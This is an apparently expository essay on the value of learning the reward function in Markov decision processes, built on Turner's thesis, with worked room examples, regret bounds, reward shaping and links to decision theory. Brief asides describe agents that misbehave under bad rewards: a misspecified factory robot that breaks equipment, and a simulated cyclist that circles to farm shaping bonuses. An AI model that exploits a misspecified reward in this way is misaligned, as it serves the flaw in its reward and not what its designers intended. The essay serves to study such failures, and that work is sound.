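# The value of learning the reward function in sequential decisions, and when it is small

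## Planning when the reward function is uncertain

An agent making a series of decisions may know how its environment works but be unsure what in it is worth having. The value of reward information is how much the agent can expect to gain from learning the right goal before it acts. Turner (2022) defined this quantity in the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* and proved that it is never negative, but left open the question of when it is small.

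The question builds on two older ideas. The Markov decision process is the usual model of choices made in sequence. Statisticians and engineers worked out the value of perfect information in the 1960s, mostly for a single choice. A world with three states is enough to explain both.

### A world with two rooms

A Markov decision process has a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions that the agent can take, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of landing in each state after a given action in a given state. It is called Markov because those chances are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The last part of the model is a reward function, R, which gives each state a number for how good it is to be there for one step.

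Suppose a robot in a start state has two actions. One takes it into room A and the other into room B, and once inside a room it can never leave. The start state gives no reward. Under the reward function R_A, room A gives a reward of 1 per step and room B gives 0. Under R_B, these rewards are swapped.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. To compare policies, the agent needs a single total reward for each, but the payments here never stop, so a plain sum would be infinite for any robot that found the paying room. The standard remedy is to multiply reward by a discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1, for each step of delay. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent. (Economists usually use "discount rate" to mean the percentage lost per period, so for them a higher rate means less patience.) γ can also be read as the probability that the process continues to the next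 step. At γ = 0.9, a robot that enters room A when R_A is right collects 0 at the start, then 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. In the wrong room it collects nothing.

### Visits times reward

Turner begins with a "rewardless" Markov decision process, which is an environment without a reward function. A policy's visit distribution lists the expected total visits to each state, where being in a state at step t counts as γ^t of a visit. For the policy "go to A" at γ = 0.9, the distribution is 1 visit to the start, 9 to room A and 0 to room B, which sum to 10. The sum is 1/(1−γ) for any policy in any environment, because the agent is in exactly one state at each step, so the visits add up to 1 + γ + γ² + ….

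The word "expected" matters when moves involve chance. If the door to room A is faulty and sends the robot into room B one time in five, the list becomes 1, 7.2 and 1.8.

The value of a policy is the sum, over states, of visits times reward. To see why, add up the same rewards in two orders. Going step by step, the expected reward at step t is the chance of being in each state times that state's reward, shrunk by γ^t. Going state by state instead, each state s contributes R(s) multiplied by all the discounted chances of being in s at steps 0, 1, 2 and onwards, and those discounted chances are exactly the visits to s. In symbols, with f(s) for the visits to s and P(s_t = s) for the chance of being in s at step t:

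V = Σ_t γ^t Σ_s P(s_t = s) R(s) = Σ_s R(s) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s) = Σ_s f(s) R(s).

With the faulty door and R_A, this gives 1×0 + 7.2×1 + 1.8×0 = 7.2.

In the last expression, the environment and the agent's behaviour appear only in f, and the goal appears only in R, so an agent that is unsure of its goal can still work out every visit distribution it could produce. There are often far fewer visit distributions than policies. The robot has two actions in each of three states, and so 2³ = 8 policies, but it has only two visit distributions from the start because its actions inside a room make no difference. Turner proves that in a deterministic environment with more than one action, there are always fewer visit distributions from a state than policies. The optimal value under a reward function is the largest value that any visit distribution yields. In the two-room world with working doors, it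 is 9 under both R_A and R_B.

### A known world and an unknown goal

The robot does not know whether R_A or R_B is right. Its prior over reward functions gives R_A probability p and R_B probability 1−p. It knows everything else, including the layout, the doors and the discount rate.

This differs from the usual picture of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. There the learner typically receives a reward signal at every step and has to discover how the environment responds. The robot has a perfect map and no signal at all. (A signal would do it little good in this particular world. By the time the first payment came, or failed to come, the robot could no longer leave the room.)

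Going to A earns 9 with probability p and otherwise nothing, so its average value is 9p. Going to B has an average value of 9(1−p). Without more information, the robot should take the door it thinks is more likely to be right, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

Turner allows much richer priors than this, over any number of reward functions, as long as the rewards stay within fixed bounds. A recurring example draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The thesis's chapters on power-seeking mostly use the prior to represent an onlooker's uncertainty about which reward function another agent will pursue, whereas the value of reward information concerns the acting agent's own uncertainty.

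### Perfect information for a single choice

Take away the sequence for a moment. The robot opens one door, receives one payment, and the story ends.

| | R_A is right | R_B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Open door A | 1 | 0 |
| Open door B | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the two columns are equally likely. Without help, either door has an average payoff of 0.5, so the best average payoff is 0.5. Now suppose that someone who is always right names the correct column before the robot chooses. The robot can then get the best payoff in that column, which is 1 in both cases, so the average of the best payoffs is 1. The value of perfect information is the average of the best payoffs minus the best average payoff, which here is 0.5. It can't be negative, since an agent that hears the answer can ignore it. A less reliable adviser can't be worth more than this.

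If the robot is already 90% sure of R_A, the best average payoff rises to 0.9 and the value of perfect information falls to 0.1. Nine times in ten the answer is "A" and the robot opens the door it would have opened anyway, so the answer adds nothing. One time in ten the answer is "B" and switching doors raises the payoff by 1, which makes the average gain 0.1. Information is valuable only when it changes a choice. A lecture in the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, gives the example of an investor whose best choice on average is a high-risk stock. An expert who is never wrong, whom the lecture calls a "clairvoyant", predicts that the market will rise, and the investor buys the same stock as before.

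The table can have more than two columns. In Turner's recurring example, each room's payoff is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Choosing either door without knowing the payoffs yields 1/2 on average, while knowing both and choosing the better one yields 2/3. Perfect information is therefore worth 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

This way of thinking came out of statistics. Raiffa (2007) recalls that he came to statistical decision theory through the books of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and of Abraham Wald, and that he gave up on classical statistics as a guide to decisions after reading Leonard Savage's 1954 book. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a reprint of a work from 1961, Raiffa and Schlaifer (2000) wanted to apply the modern theory of utility and subjective probability to the economics of sampling. A firm that can pay for a larger sample, for example, needs to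 know what the extra data would be worth. One chapter treats the value of information together with "opportunity loss", the amount by which a choice falls short of the best one available in hindsight. The second calculation above was of this kind, since the value of perfect information equals the average opportunity loss of the choice the agent would have made without it.

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, devoted a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory", to the idea. He knew Raiffa's work at first hand. *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a memorial article in OR/MS Today by four colleagues, mentions numerous exchanges between the two before Howard moved to Stanford in 1965. In the paper's example, a company is bidding for a contract that will go to the lowest sealed bid. The company is unsure of its own costs and of the lowest rival bid, and the question is how much it should pay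 to learn one or the other.

To see how far apart the answers can be, suppose the company's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2, independently of the cost.

- With no information, a bid of b wins with probability 1 − b/2 and earns b − 1/2 on average when it wins. The product is largest at b = 5/4, where the expected profit is 3/4 × 3/8 = 9/32, about 0.28.
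- If the company knows the rival bid, it bids just below it whenever the rival bid is above 1/2, its own average cost, and otherwise stays out. Its expected profit is 9/16, about 0.56. Knowing the rival bid is worth 9/32.
- If it knows its own cost c instead, its best bid is 1 + c/2 and its expected profit is (2−c)²/8, which averages 7/24 over the possible costs, about 0.29. Knowing the cost is worth 7/24 − 9/32 = 1/96.

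So learning the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much to the company as learning its own cost. The company is uncertain about its cost, but learning it would change the bid only a little. Turner's question is about this kind of situation, where an agent knows little about something and still has little reason to find out.

### From one choice to many

Howard also did early work on sequences of choices. As a doctoral student at MIT, Howard met Richard Bellman, the inventor of dynamic programming, and devised policy iteration, a method for finding the best policy in a Markov decision process. According to OR/MS Today, modern reinforcement learning builds directly on the work of both. Policy iteration starts from any policy, computes its value from every state, changes the action wherever another would do better, and repeats until nothing changes. For example, under R_A with γ = 0.9, the robot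 might start with the policy "go to B". Being in room A is worth 10 and being in room B is worth 0, so the start state is worth 0 too. Switching to "go to A" raises the start state's value to 0.9 × 10 = 9. A second pass changes nothing.

The method requires a known reward function. When the agent has only a prior, the problem can still be written as a payoff table, with a row for each policy, a column for each reward function, and the policy's value in each cell. For the two-room world, the table is the one above with 9 in place of 1. Turner's definition is essentially the one-shot definition applied to this larger table. But the number of policies grows quickly. An environment with ten states and four actions in each has 4¹⁰ policies, just over a million. The rows are also no longer a given list of independent options, because the environment's dynamics determine which policies exist and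 how much they differ.

The robot's first step determines all its later ones because it cannot leave the room it enters. If a one-step corridor connected the rooms, a robot that went to B when R_A is correct could cross to A on its next move. It would then earn 8.1 instead of the 9 it would have earned by going to A first. The corridor helps only if the robot learns of its mistake while it is in room B.

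Discounting changes the size of the stakes. Entering the wrong room loses the agent γ/(1−γ) in discounted reward, which is 9 at γ = 0.9 but only 1 at γ = 0.5, even though the rooms and the agent's doubt about them are the same. Information can also arrive after the agent has begun to act, as in another chapter of Turner, where a human reveals the reward function at a random later step. The one-shot theory covers a single choice in a table, with no later steps, so it can't be used to decide whether to wait.

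### Where the question comes from

Turner's thesis covers the definition, the question (numbered F.108) and the proof of non-negativity in less than a page, under the heading "Discovering the true reward function" in an appendix of additional results. The thesis as a whole is about artificial agents whose designers have trouble saying what they want. In one of its examples, a robotic factory assistant with a badly specified reward function breaks expensive equipment before anyone can correct it, so even a perfect new reward function comes too late.

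If an agent knows that its reward function may be wrong, it can buy an answer, ask someone and take up their time, or wait in case the uncertainty resolves itself. Each option has a drawback, and the value of reward information is the most the agent should give up for an answer before acting. When that value is small, the agent does best to act on its current beliefs, but an answer can be worth a large sacrifice when the value is large, as it is for a patient robot facing two doors it cannot tell apart.

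## How the value of learning the reward function is defined

Turner's definition compares the expected reward of an informed agent, which is told the true reward function before it acts, with that of an uninformed agent, which never learns it. The informed agent follows the best policy for that reward function, but what the uninformed agent should do is less obvious.

### Planning for the mean reward function

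Planning for the most likely reward function isn't always best for the uninformed agent. Suppose the robot's world has a third room, C, which gives a reward of 0.6 per step under both R_A and R_B, and that the two are equally likely. At γ = 0.9, going to room A yields 9 if R_A is right and 0 if R_B is, for an average of 4.5. Going to room C yields 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 in either case. Room C is therefore the best choice for a robot that can't tell which reward function is right, even though it isn't the best room under either one.

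The robot can find this answer by planning for the mean reward function, R̄, which gives each state its average reward under the prior. Here R̄ pays 0.5 in room A, 0.5 in room B and 0.6 in room C. The method works in general because a policy's value is visits times reward. Take any policy π with visit distribution f, and write E for an average over the prior. The policy's average value is

E[Σ_s f(s) R(s)] = Σ_s f(s) E[R(s)] = Σ_s f(s) R̄(s).

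The visits f(s) come outside the average because they depend on the environment and the policy, not on which reward function is right. So a policy's average value over the prior equals its value under R̄, and the policy with the highest average value is the one that is optimal for R̄. (Turner restricts the prior to bounded rewards, which ensures that the averages exist.)

The result is older than Turner's thesis. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to turn an expert's actions into a probability distribution over reward functions, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) credits them with the basic version of the argument about means. The newer paper extends the argument to continuous states and uses it to justify training a model to predict rewards with the least squared error. With enough data, such a model predicts the mean of the reward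 functions that fit the evidence, which is all a planner needs. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to carry an object to a goal that was indicated only by gestures. Policies trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, against 90% for policies trained on the true rewards. The difference is a kind of regret, though some of it probably comes from model-fitting errors rather than real doubt about the goal.

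The argument assumes that the agent learns nothing about the reward function while acting. If the robot could observe each reward when it arrived, it could change course in response. Its visits would then depend on which reward function was right, so they could no longer be factored out of the average over reward functions.

### The definition, and why the value is never negative

Fix a start state and a discount rate, and write V*(R) for the optimal value under reward function R. Turner's Definition F.107 is then

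value of reward information = E[V*(R)] − V*(R̄).

The first term is what the informed agent earns on average, and the second is what the uninformed agent earns by planning for the mean. (A rescaled version of the first term is the basis of POWER, Turner's measure of how much an agent can achieve from a state.)

In the original two-room world, where R_A has probability p, the informed robot earns γ/(1−γ) whichever answer it hears. The mean reward function pays p in room A and 1−p in room B, so the uninformed robot earns max(p, 1−p) · γ/(1−γ). Subtracting gives

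value of reward information = min(p, 1−p) · γ/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.9, the value of the answer is 4.5 when p = 0.5 and 0.9 when p = 0.9. With room C added and p = 0.5, the value is 9 − 5.4 = 3.6. Adding a decent room that gives the same reward under both reward functions makes the answer less valuable, even though the robot is still just as unsure about rooms A and B.

Turner's proof that the value is never negative (Proposition F.109) is a single chain. Writing V_π(R) for the value of policy π under R,

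V*(R̄) = max_π V_π(R̄) = max_π E[V_π(R)] ≤ E[max_π V_π(R)] = E[V*(R)].

The first and last steps use the definition of optimal value, and the second uses the fact about means above. The inequality compares an agent that must use one policy for every reward function in the prior, on the left, with an agent that knows the reward function and can choose a different policy for each, on the right. Any single policy, including the best one, earns at most V*(R) under each R, so it earns at most E[V*(R)] on average.

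### The value as expected regret

A short derivation turns the definition into a form that is easier to work with. Let π̄ be a policy that is optimal for the mean reward function. By the argument about means, V*(R̄) = V_π̄(R̄) = E[V_π̄(R)]. Putting this into the definition gives

value of reward information = E[V*(R) − V_π̄(R)].

The quantity in brackets is regret, the value the agent loses under the right reward function by following a policy that isn't optimal for it. So the value of learning the reward function equals the expected regret of the policy the agent would follow if it learned nothing. Similarly, the value of perfect information about a single choice equals the expected opportunity loss.

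The expected regret of a policy π is E[V*(R)] − V_π(R̄), which is smallest when π is optimal for the mean reward R̄. The expected regret of any policy is therefore an upper bound on the value of reward information. To show that this value is small, it is enough to find one policy with low expected regret, even if it is not optimal for R̄.

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), a learner uses the same quantity to choose the environment in which it watches a human expert and tries to work out the reward function. In the paper's mazes, the expert walks to the nearest of three goal squares and avoids lava. If the learner kept watching the expert in one maze, it would discover only the goal nearest the start. For each maze, the learner finds the policy with the smallest expected regret under its current beliefs, and it then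 picks the maze in which that smallest regret is largest. By the identity above, this is the maze where learning the reward function is worth most.

Kleine Buening and colleagues contrast this with methods that try to reduce uncertainty for its own sake, which can use up the expert's time on squares that no optimal policy would visit. They also prove that if the smallest expected regret is zero in every available environment, a policy planned for the mean reward function is optimal in all of them.

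### Why the gap exists

Optimal value is a maximum over finitely many visit distributions, each of which gives a value that is linear in the rewards. Its graph is therefore made of flat pieces that meet at kinks. Optimal value is also convex, which means that its value halfway between two reward functions is never above the average of its values at those two.

This also follows from two facts in Turner's Lemma F.100, which comes from unpublished work by Jacob Stavrianos. Multiplying all rewards by a number r ≥ 0 multiplies optimal value by r, and V*(R₁ + R₂) ≤ V*(R₁) + V*(R₂). For any weight λ between 0 and 1, then,

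V*(λR₁ + (1−λ)R₂) ≤ V*(λR₁) + V*((1−λ)R₂) = λV*(R₁) + (1−λ)V*(R₂).

Jensen's inequality extends this from two points to any probability distribution, so V*(R̄) ≤ E[V*(R)]. The value of reward information is the difference, E[V*(R)] − V*(R̄). In the two-room world at γ = 0.9, V*(R̄) falls linearly from 9 at p = 0 to 4.5 at p = 0.5, then rises linearly back to 9 at p = 1. The informed robot averages 9 at every p, so the value of reward information is 4.5 at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

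In Corollary F.101 of the thesis, Turner mistakenly calls optimal value "concave" in the reward function, citing Lemma F.100, which implies that it is convex. If optimal value were concave, Jensen's inequality would be reversed and learning the reward function could never have positive value. The mistake doesn't affect Proposition F.109, whose proof doesn't use the corollary.

Convexity also lets us compare priors. Suppose we make a prior noisier by adding random amounts to the rewards, and these amounts average zero whatever the original reward function was. The mean reward function stays the same, so V*(R̄) doesn't change, while E[V*(R)] stays the same or rises. Learning the reward function is therefore at least as valuable under the noisier prior. The table shows several beliefs about the two rooms at γ = 0.9. In every row, each room gives an average reward of 1/2, so the uninformed robot's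 expected return is 4.5.

| Belief about what the rooms pay per step | Informed robot's average | Value of reward information |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays exactly 1/2 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Each pays an independent, uniform amount from 0 to 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Each pays 0 or 1 on its own coin toss | 6.75 | 2.25 |
| One coin toss decides which room pays 1 and which pays 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| One coin toss decides whether both pay 1 or both pay 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

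Noise increases over the first three rows, and the value rises with it. In the last three, the robot is equally unsure about each room taken by itself, but the value ranges from 0 to 4.5. Only the difference between the rooms matters to the robot, and it can be very unsure about both rooms while knowing that there is no difference between them.

### A bound that separates the environment from the prior

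Calculating the value exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward function in the prior. A crude upper bound takes much less work and separates the environment's contribution from the prior's. Its derivation starts from the regret identity.

Let D = R − R̄ be the difference between the right reward function and the mean, state by state. Let f_R be the visit distribution of an optimal policy for R, and f̄ that of the policy π̄. Using a dot for "multiply state by state and add up", the regret of π̄ under R is

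(f_R − f̄)·R = (f_R − f̄)·R̄ + (f_R − f̄)·D ≤ (f_R − f̄)·D.

The inequality holds because f̄ is optimal for R̄, so switching from f̄ to f_R can't raise the value under R̄.

Both visit distributions add up to 1/(1−γ), so any extra visits that f_R makes to some states must come from visits to others. The total amount moved is the total-variation distance between them, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. At best, the switch moves every one of those visits from the state where D is lowest to the state where D is highest. Each moved visit then gains the spread of D, meaning its maximum minus its minimum over the states. The regret is therefore at most the distance between f_R and f̄ times the spread of D. Replacing that distance with the largest one between any two visit distributions attainable from the start state, and averaging over the prior, gives

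value of reward information ≤ (largest total-variation distance) × E[spread of R − R̄].

The distance depends only on the environment and the discount rate, and the expected spread depends only on the prior. If either is small enough compared with the other, learning the reward function can't be worth much. If the agent is unsure only about a constant added to the reward in every state, the spread is zero and so is the bound, which is correct because this uncertainty is harmless.

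In the two-room world at γ = 0.9, going to B instead of A moves 9 visits from one room to the other, so the distance is 9. With p = 0.5, R_A differs from the mean by +0.5 in room A and −0.5 in room B, a spread of 1. R_B has the same spread, so the bound is 9 × 1 = 9, twice the true value of 4.5. With p = 0.9, the spread is 0.2 under R_A and 1.8 under R_B, and the average weighted by probability is 0.36. The bound is then 9 × 0.36 = 3.24, and the true value is 0.9.

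At p = 0.5, all of the excess comes from using the largest distance throughout. If the uninformed robot goes to room A and R_A turns out to be right, f_R and f̄ are the same and the regret is zero, but the bound still counts 9 moved visits. At p = 0.9, some of the excess also comes from the derivation having dropped the term in R̄ that reflects how heavily the robot's beliefs favour room A.

A slightly different derivation gives a tighter bound. Since f_R·R̄ is at most V*(R̄), the value of reward information is at most E[f_R·D]. D averages zero in every state, so subtracting c·D inside the expectation, for any fixed visit distribution c, doesn't change the result. The same argument about moved visits then gives a bound that uses the largest distance from c instead of the largest distance between two policies. If c is the visit distribution of a robot that tosses a fair coin at the start,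 and so makes 4.5 expected visits to each room, every policy is within 4.5 of c. At p = 0.5 the new bound is 4.5, which equals the true value.

### The problem of units

A weakness of this definition is that the value of learning the reward function depends on how each candidate reward function is scaled. In the example, both rooms give a reward of 1 per step. Suppose we multiply R_B by 10, so that room B gives 10 per step. A robot that knew R_B was right would behave as before, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. A robot that is unsure can behave differently. At p = 0.9, the original mean reward function gives 0.9 in room A and 0.1 in room B, so the robot goes to A and the answer is worth 0.9. After the change, room B gives 10 × 0.1 = 1 on average, so the uninformed robot goes to B and earns 9, while the informed robot averages 0.9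 × 9 + 0.1 × 90 = 17.1. The answer is now worth 8.1, nine times as much as before.

If room B gives a reward of k under R_B, the value of learning the reward function is min(p, (1−p)k) · γ/(1−γ). By contrast, adding a constant c to R_B in every state does not change this value, because both terms of the definition rise by (1−p)c/(1−γ).

Boutilier (2003) examined this problem for software that chooses on a user's behalf without knowing the user's preferences. Such software might average each decision's expected utility over the possible utility functions, but Boutilier pointed out that the resulting choices are sensitive to exactly how those functions are written. In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, Chajewska, Getoor, Norman and colleagues (1998) group patients by their preferences over medical outcomes, and they require utility functions to share a zero point and a scale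 before they are compared. They mention a common practice of including the patient's own death among the outcomes, on the presumption that it is equally bad for everyone, which fixes only one of the two points a full scale needs.

The value of reward information requires only that the candidate reward functions share a scale. Someone has to decide whether a step in room A, if R_A is right, matters as much as a step in room B, if R_B is right. When both are guesses about what one person wants, it may be possible to settle this, for instance by asking what the person would pay in each case. It is much harder when the candidates are different moral views or the wishes of different people. Turner's priors already set the scale because they are distributions over actual numbers. For example, a prior that draws every state's reward uniformly between 0 and 1 puts all its reward functions on one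 scale.

### Choosing a menu before knowing one's tastes

Economists arrived at much the same structure by studying menus. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied a person who first chooses a set of options and later picks one item from it, like someone who chooses a restaurant in the morning and a dish in the evening. The person considers any set at least as good as each of its subsets, and may strictly prefer two sets combined to either alone.

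A person who is unsure about their future tastes would have preferences like these. If taste t has probability p_t and gives item x the utility u_t(x), the value of a menu M is

U(M) = Σ_t p_t · max over x in M of u_t(x).

To value a menu, a person takes the best item under each possible taste and averages the values of those items over the tastes. Suppose someone is equally likely to want fish or meat this evening, and gets 1 from the preferred dish and 0 from the other. A restaurant that serves only fish or only meat is worth 0.5, and one that serves both is worth 1.

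If the dishes are visit distributions and the tastes are reward functions, U(M) is the informed agent's average value, E[V*(R)]. An agent with no information has to choose before learning the reward function, like a diner who orders in the morning, so its best result is the value of the best single-item menu. The value of reward information is therefore U(M) minus the largest U({x}). In the restaurant example this is 0.5, which is how much a person would give up to order in the evening instead of the morning.

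Turner takes the prior as given, while Kreps starts from a person's ranking of menus and infers the tastes that would explain it. The problem of units reappears here in a different form, because a taste's probability and its utilities enter the formula for U(M) only as a product. Halving a taste's probability and doubling its utilities therefore leaves the ranking of menus unchanged. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, objects that existing models can't separate what people believe about their future tastes from the tastes themselves, and proposes looking at how the choice of menu changes with outside information.

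*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) uses a richer set of options than Kreps did, and shows that the set of possible future tastes is then essentially unique. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) combines the choice of menu with the later choice from it, which is enough to determine both the probabilities and the size of the utilities. The robot, though, is in the same position as Kreps's diner, because its choice of door and the most it would give up for an answer depend only on the products p and (1−p)k. Someone watching it couldn't tell a robot that thinks R_B is unlikely but very important from one that thinks R_B is fairly likely and moderately important.

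### Proportional regret and the worst case

One way to avoid choosing a common scale is to measure regret under each reward function against that function's own range. Turner defines the proportional regret of a policy π under R as

(V*(R) − V_π(R)) / (V*(R) − V_min(R)),

where V_min(R) is the value of the worst policy. It is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. If all policies do equally well under R, Turner sets it to 0. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies the top and bottom alike, and adding a constant to every reward cancels out. Under R_B, going to room A has a proportional regret of 1 whether room B pays 1 or 10.

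Dividing the regret by V*(R) alone would correct for the scale of the reward but not for a constant added to it. If R_B gave an extra 1 per step in every state, going to room B would earn 19 and going to room A would earn 10. The regret of going to A would still be 9, but as a fraction of the optimal value it would fall from 1 to 9/19.

With proportional regret, we can assess how well an agent can perform without having to assign any probabilities. Regan and Boutilier, whose work Turner builds on, choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over a set of possible reward functions. Turner's Theorem F.243 applies when this set contains both a reward function R and a reversed version of it, −mR + b with m positive. If the agent's choices make any difference under R, every policy then has a worst-case proportional regret of at least 1/2.

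The proof takes only a few lines. Since rescaling and constants make no difference, it is enough to compare R with −R. Changing the sign of every reward changes the sign of every policy's value, so the best policy becomes the worst and the worst becomes the best. The proportional regret of π under −R is therefore

(V_π(R) − V_min(R)) / (V*(R) − V_min(R)) = 1 − (proportional regret of π under R).

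If π has proportional regret x under R, it has proportional regret 1 − x under the reverse of R, so the larger of the two is at least 1/2. In the two-room world, R_B is the reverse of R_A with respect to the rooms. A robot that goes straight to either room has a worst-case proportional regret of 1. It can lower this to 1/2 by tossing a coin at the start to choose the room.

The condition is easy to meet. By Turner's Proposition F.244, it holds whenever the set includes every reward function with rewards between some pair of bounds, unless the agent has no meaningful choice to make. Even the best policy can lose more than 1/2 of the range in the worst case. If exactly one of ten rooms gives a reward, and it could be any of them, the robot can do no better than choose at random, which loses 9/10 of the range in the worst case.

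*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) contains an earlier version of the theorem, for an agent that receives a reward signal that may be false. The proof pairs each reward function R, with rewards between 0 and 1, with its reverse 1 − R, and chooses the corruption so that the agent sees the same signal in both cases. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards over t steps in the two cases add up to t, so its worst-case regret is at least half the maximum.

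*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) applies this to learning from people. If a person could be irrational in any way, their behaviour is compatible with any reward function. Watching them therefore doesn't shrink the set of possible reward functions unless we assume something about how their choices relate to their goals.

Maximising expected reward does not protect an agent against the worst case. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* also considers an agent that maximises its expected true reward in a world where at most two states give false signals and the agent can move freely between states. After exploring, the agent settles in the state with the highest expected true reward. There is always a possible world in which that state is one of the worst and another gives the maximum reward. With n states whose signals might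 be false, the worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n.

These results don't imply that learning the reward function is worth a lot. If R and its reverse are equally likely, every policy has an expected proportional regret of 1/2, because the average of x and 1 − x is 1/2. This is why the answer is worth 4.5 out of a possible 9 in the two-room world at p = 0.5. But if the robot is 90% sure of R_A, going to room A has an expected regret of only 0.9, although its worst-case proportional regret is still 1. A robot that minimized only its worst-case proportional regret would still toss a coin to choose a room, which has an expected regret of 4.5.

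## When the likely reward functions favour the same policy

An agent can be very unsure which reward function is right and still gain nothing from finding out, because the same behaviour may be best under every candidate.

### When the value is exactly zero

The value of reward information is zero if and only if one policy is optimal for every reward function in the prior, except possibly a set with total probability zero. If the prior covers finitely many reward functions, the policy must be optimal for every one with positive probability.

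The proof uses the fact that the value equals the expected regret of π̄, the policy that is optimal for the mean reward function. Regret is never negative, so its expectation can be zero only if it is zero with probability 1. So if the value is zero, π̄ is optimal for almost every reward function. Conversely, if some policy π is optimal for almost every reward function, its expected regret is zero. The expected regret of any policy is an upper bound on the value, and the value can't be negative, so the value is zero too.

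The proof also gives a way to check whether any policy is optimal for almost every reward function. If one is, π̄ is too, so an agent can plan once for the mean reward function and test only the resulting policy against each candidate.

Every pair of reward functions can share an optimal policy without all of them sharing one. For example, a robot might have three rooms to choose from and three equally likely reward functions, each of which pays 0 in a different room and 1 per step in the other two. Any two of these reward functions have an optimal room in common, but no room is optimal for all three. Each room pays 2/3 per step on average, and a robot that knows the reward function always gets 1, so at γ = 0.9 learning the reward function is worth 9 × 1/3 = 3. Examples like this need ties, because if each reward function has only one optimal visit distribution, agreement between every pair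 implies that they all agree. Turner proves (Lemma F.106) that under any continuous prior, reward functions with more than one optimal visit distribution have probability zero.

### Scale, constants and shaping

The simplest case of full agreement is a prior in which every reward function is a positive multiple of the same R, plus a constant. The robot might know that only room A gives reward, but not whether the reward is 1 or 1,000 per step. Its return could be 9 or 9,000, but it would gain nothing by finding out which. Scale matters only when the robot must weigh reward functions that favour different policies, such as R_A and R_B.

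Reward functions can also look quite different and still agree on every choice. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied "shaping", the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learning agent towards its goal. These rewards attach to moves from one state to another, so visits now have to count moves instead of states, but the definition of the value of reward information otherwise carries over. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number. For a move from s to s′, add

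F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To check that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged, add up the extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The extra reward at step t, after discounting, is γ^(t+1)Φ(s_(t+1)) − γ^tΦ(s_t). The positive part of each term cancels the negative part of the next, so the total after T steps is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The first part goes to zero as T grows if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the proof in this form. Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and every other policy keeps the same regret.

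In the two-room world at γ = 0.9, let Φ be 5 in room A and 0 elsewhere. The robot gets a bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for walking into room A, then a penalty of 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 for each step it spends there. The penalties have a discounted total of 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, which cancels the bonus. A constant reward is also a kind of shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that setting Φ to c/(γ−1) in every state adds c to the reward at every step.

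Bonuses that don't have this form can do real damage. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that pays 1 for each step and earns 100 at the goal. If each step in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, going forward and back yields a profit of 1, and the bicycle does better by circling than by arriving. This happened to Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998. Their simulated rider got a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away, and it drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. A potential-based bonus would have charged the rider for turning back. (With discounting, a single trip round a loop can still bring in a positive amount of shaping reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. It's the sum over the whole path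 that is the same for every policy.)

Shaping does not change the value of reward information, even when the reward functions favour different policies. If each reward function R has its own potential Φ_R, shaping changes every policy's value under R by −Φ_R(s₀). The average value therefore changes by −E[Φ_R(s₀)] for both the informed agent and every fixed policy, including the best one, so the difference between the informed agent's average and the best fixed policy's average stays the same.

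Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any additive change that isn't potential-based can change which policy is optimal in some environment. But an agent that knows its environment only needs the optimal policy to stay the same in that one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats potential-based shaping as part of a larger class of changes that preserve the optimal policies when the environment is fixed.

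### Disagreement about states the agent would never visit

Some of those further changes involve rewards in places the agent can't or wouldn't go. Rewards on impossible moves don't affect any return, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) lists changes to them as harmless. Rewards in reachable states may also have no effect on the best policy if something better is always available.

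Learning the reward function can become valuable when the environment changes, even if the robot's beliefs stay the same. Suppose a robot considers two reward functions equally likely. Both give 1 per step in room X, but one gives 0.5 in room Y and 0 in room Z, and the other does the reverse. The robot goes to X in either case, so learning which function is correct is worth nothing. If someone locks room X, the robot has to choose between Y and Z. It then averages 0.25 per step if it doesn't know which function is correct and 0.5 if it does, so at γ = 0.9 knowing is worth 2.25. Gleave and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent has learned a user's ranking of three states with the last two swapped. They use it to warn that a learned reward function can look perfect in one environment and fail in a slightly different one.

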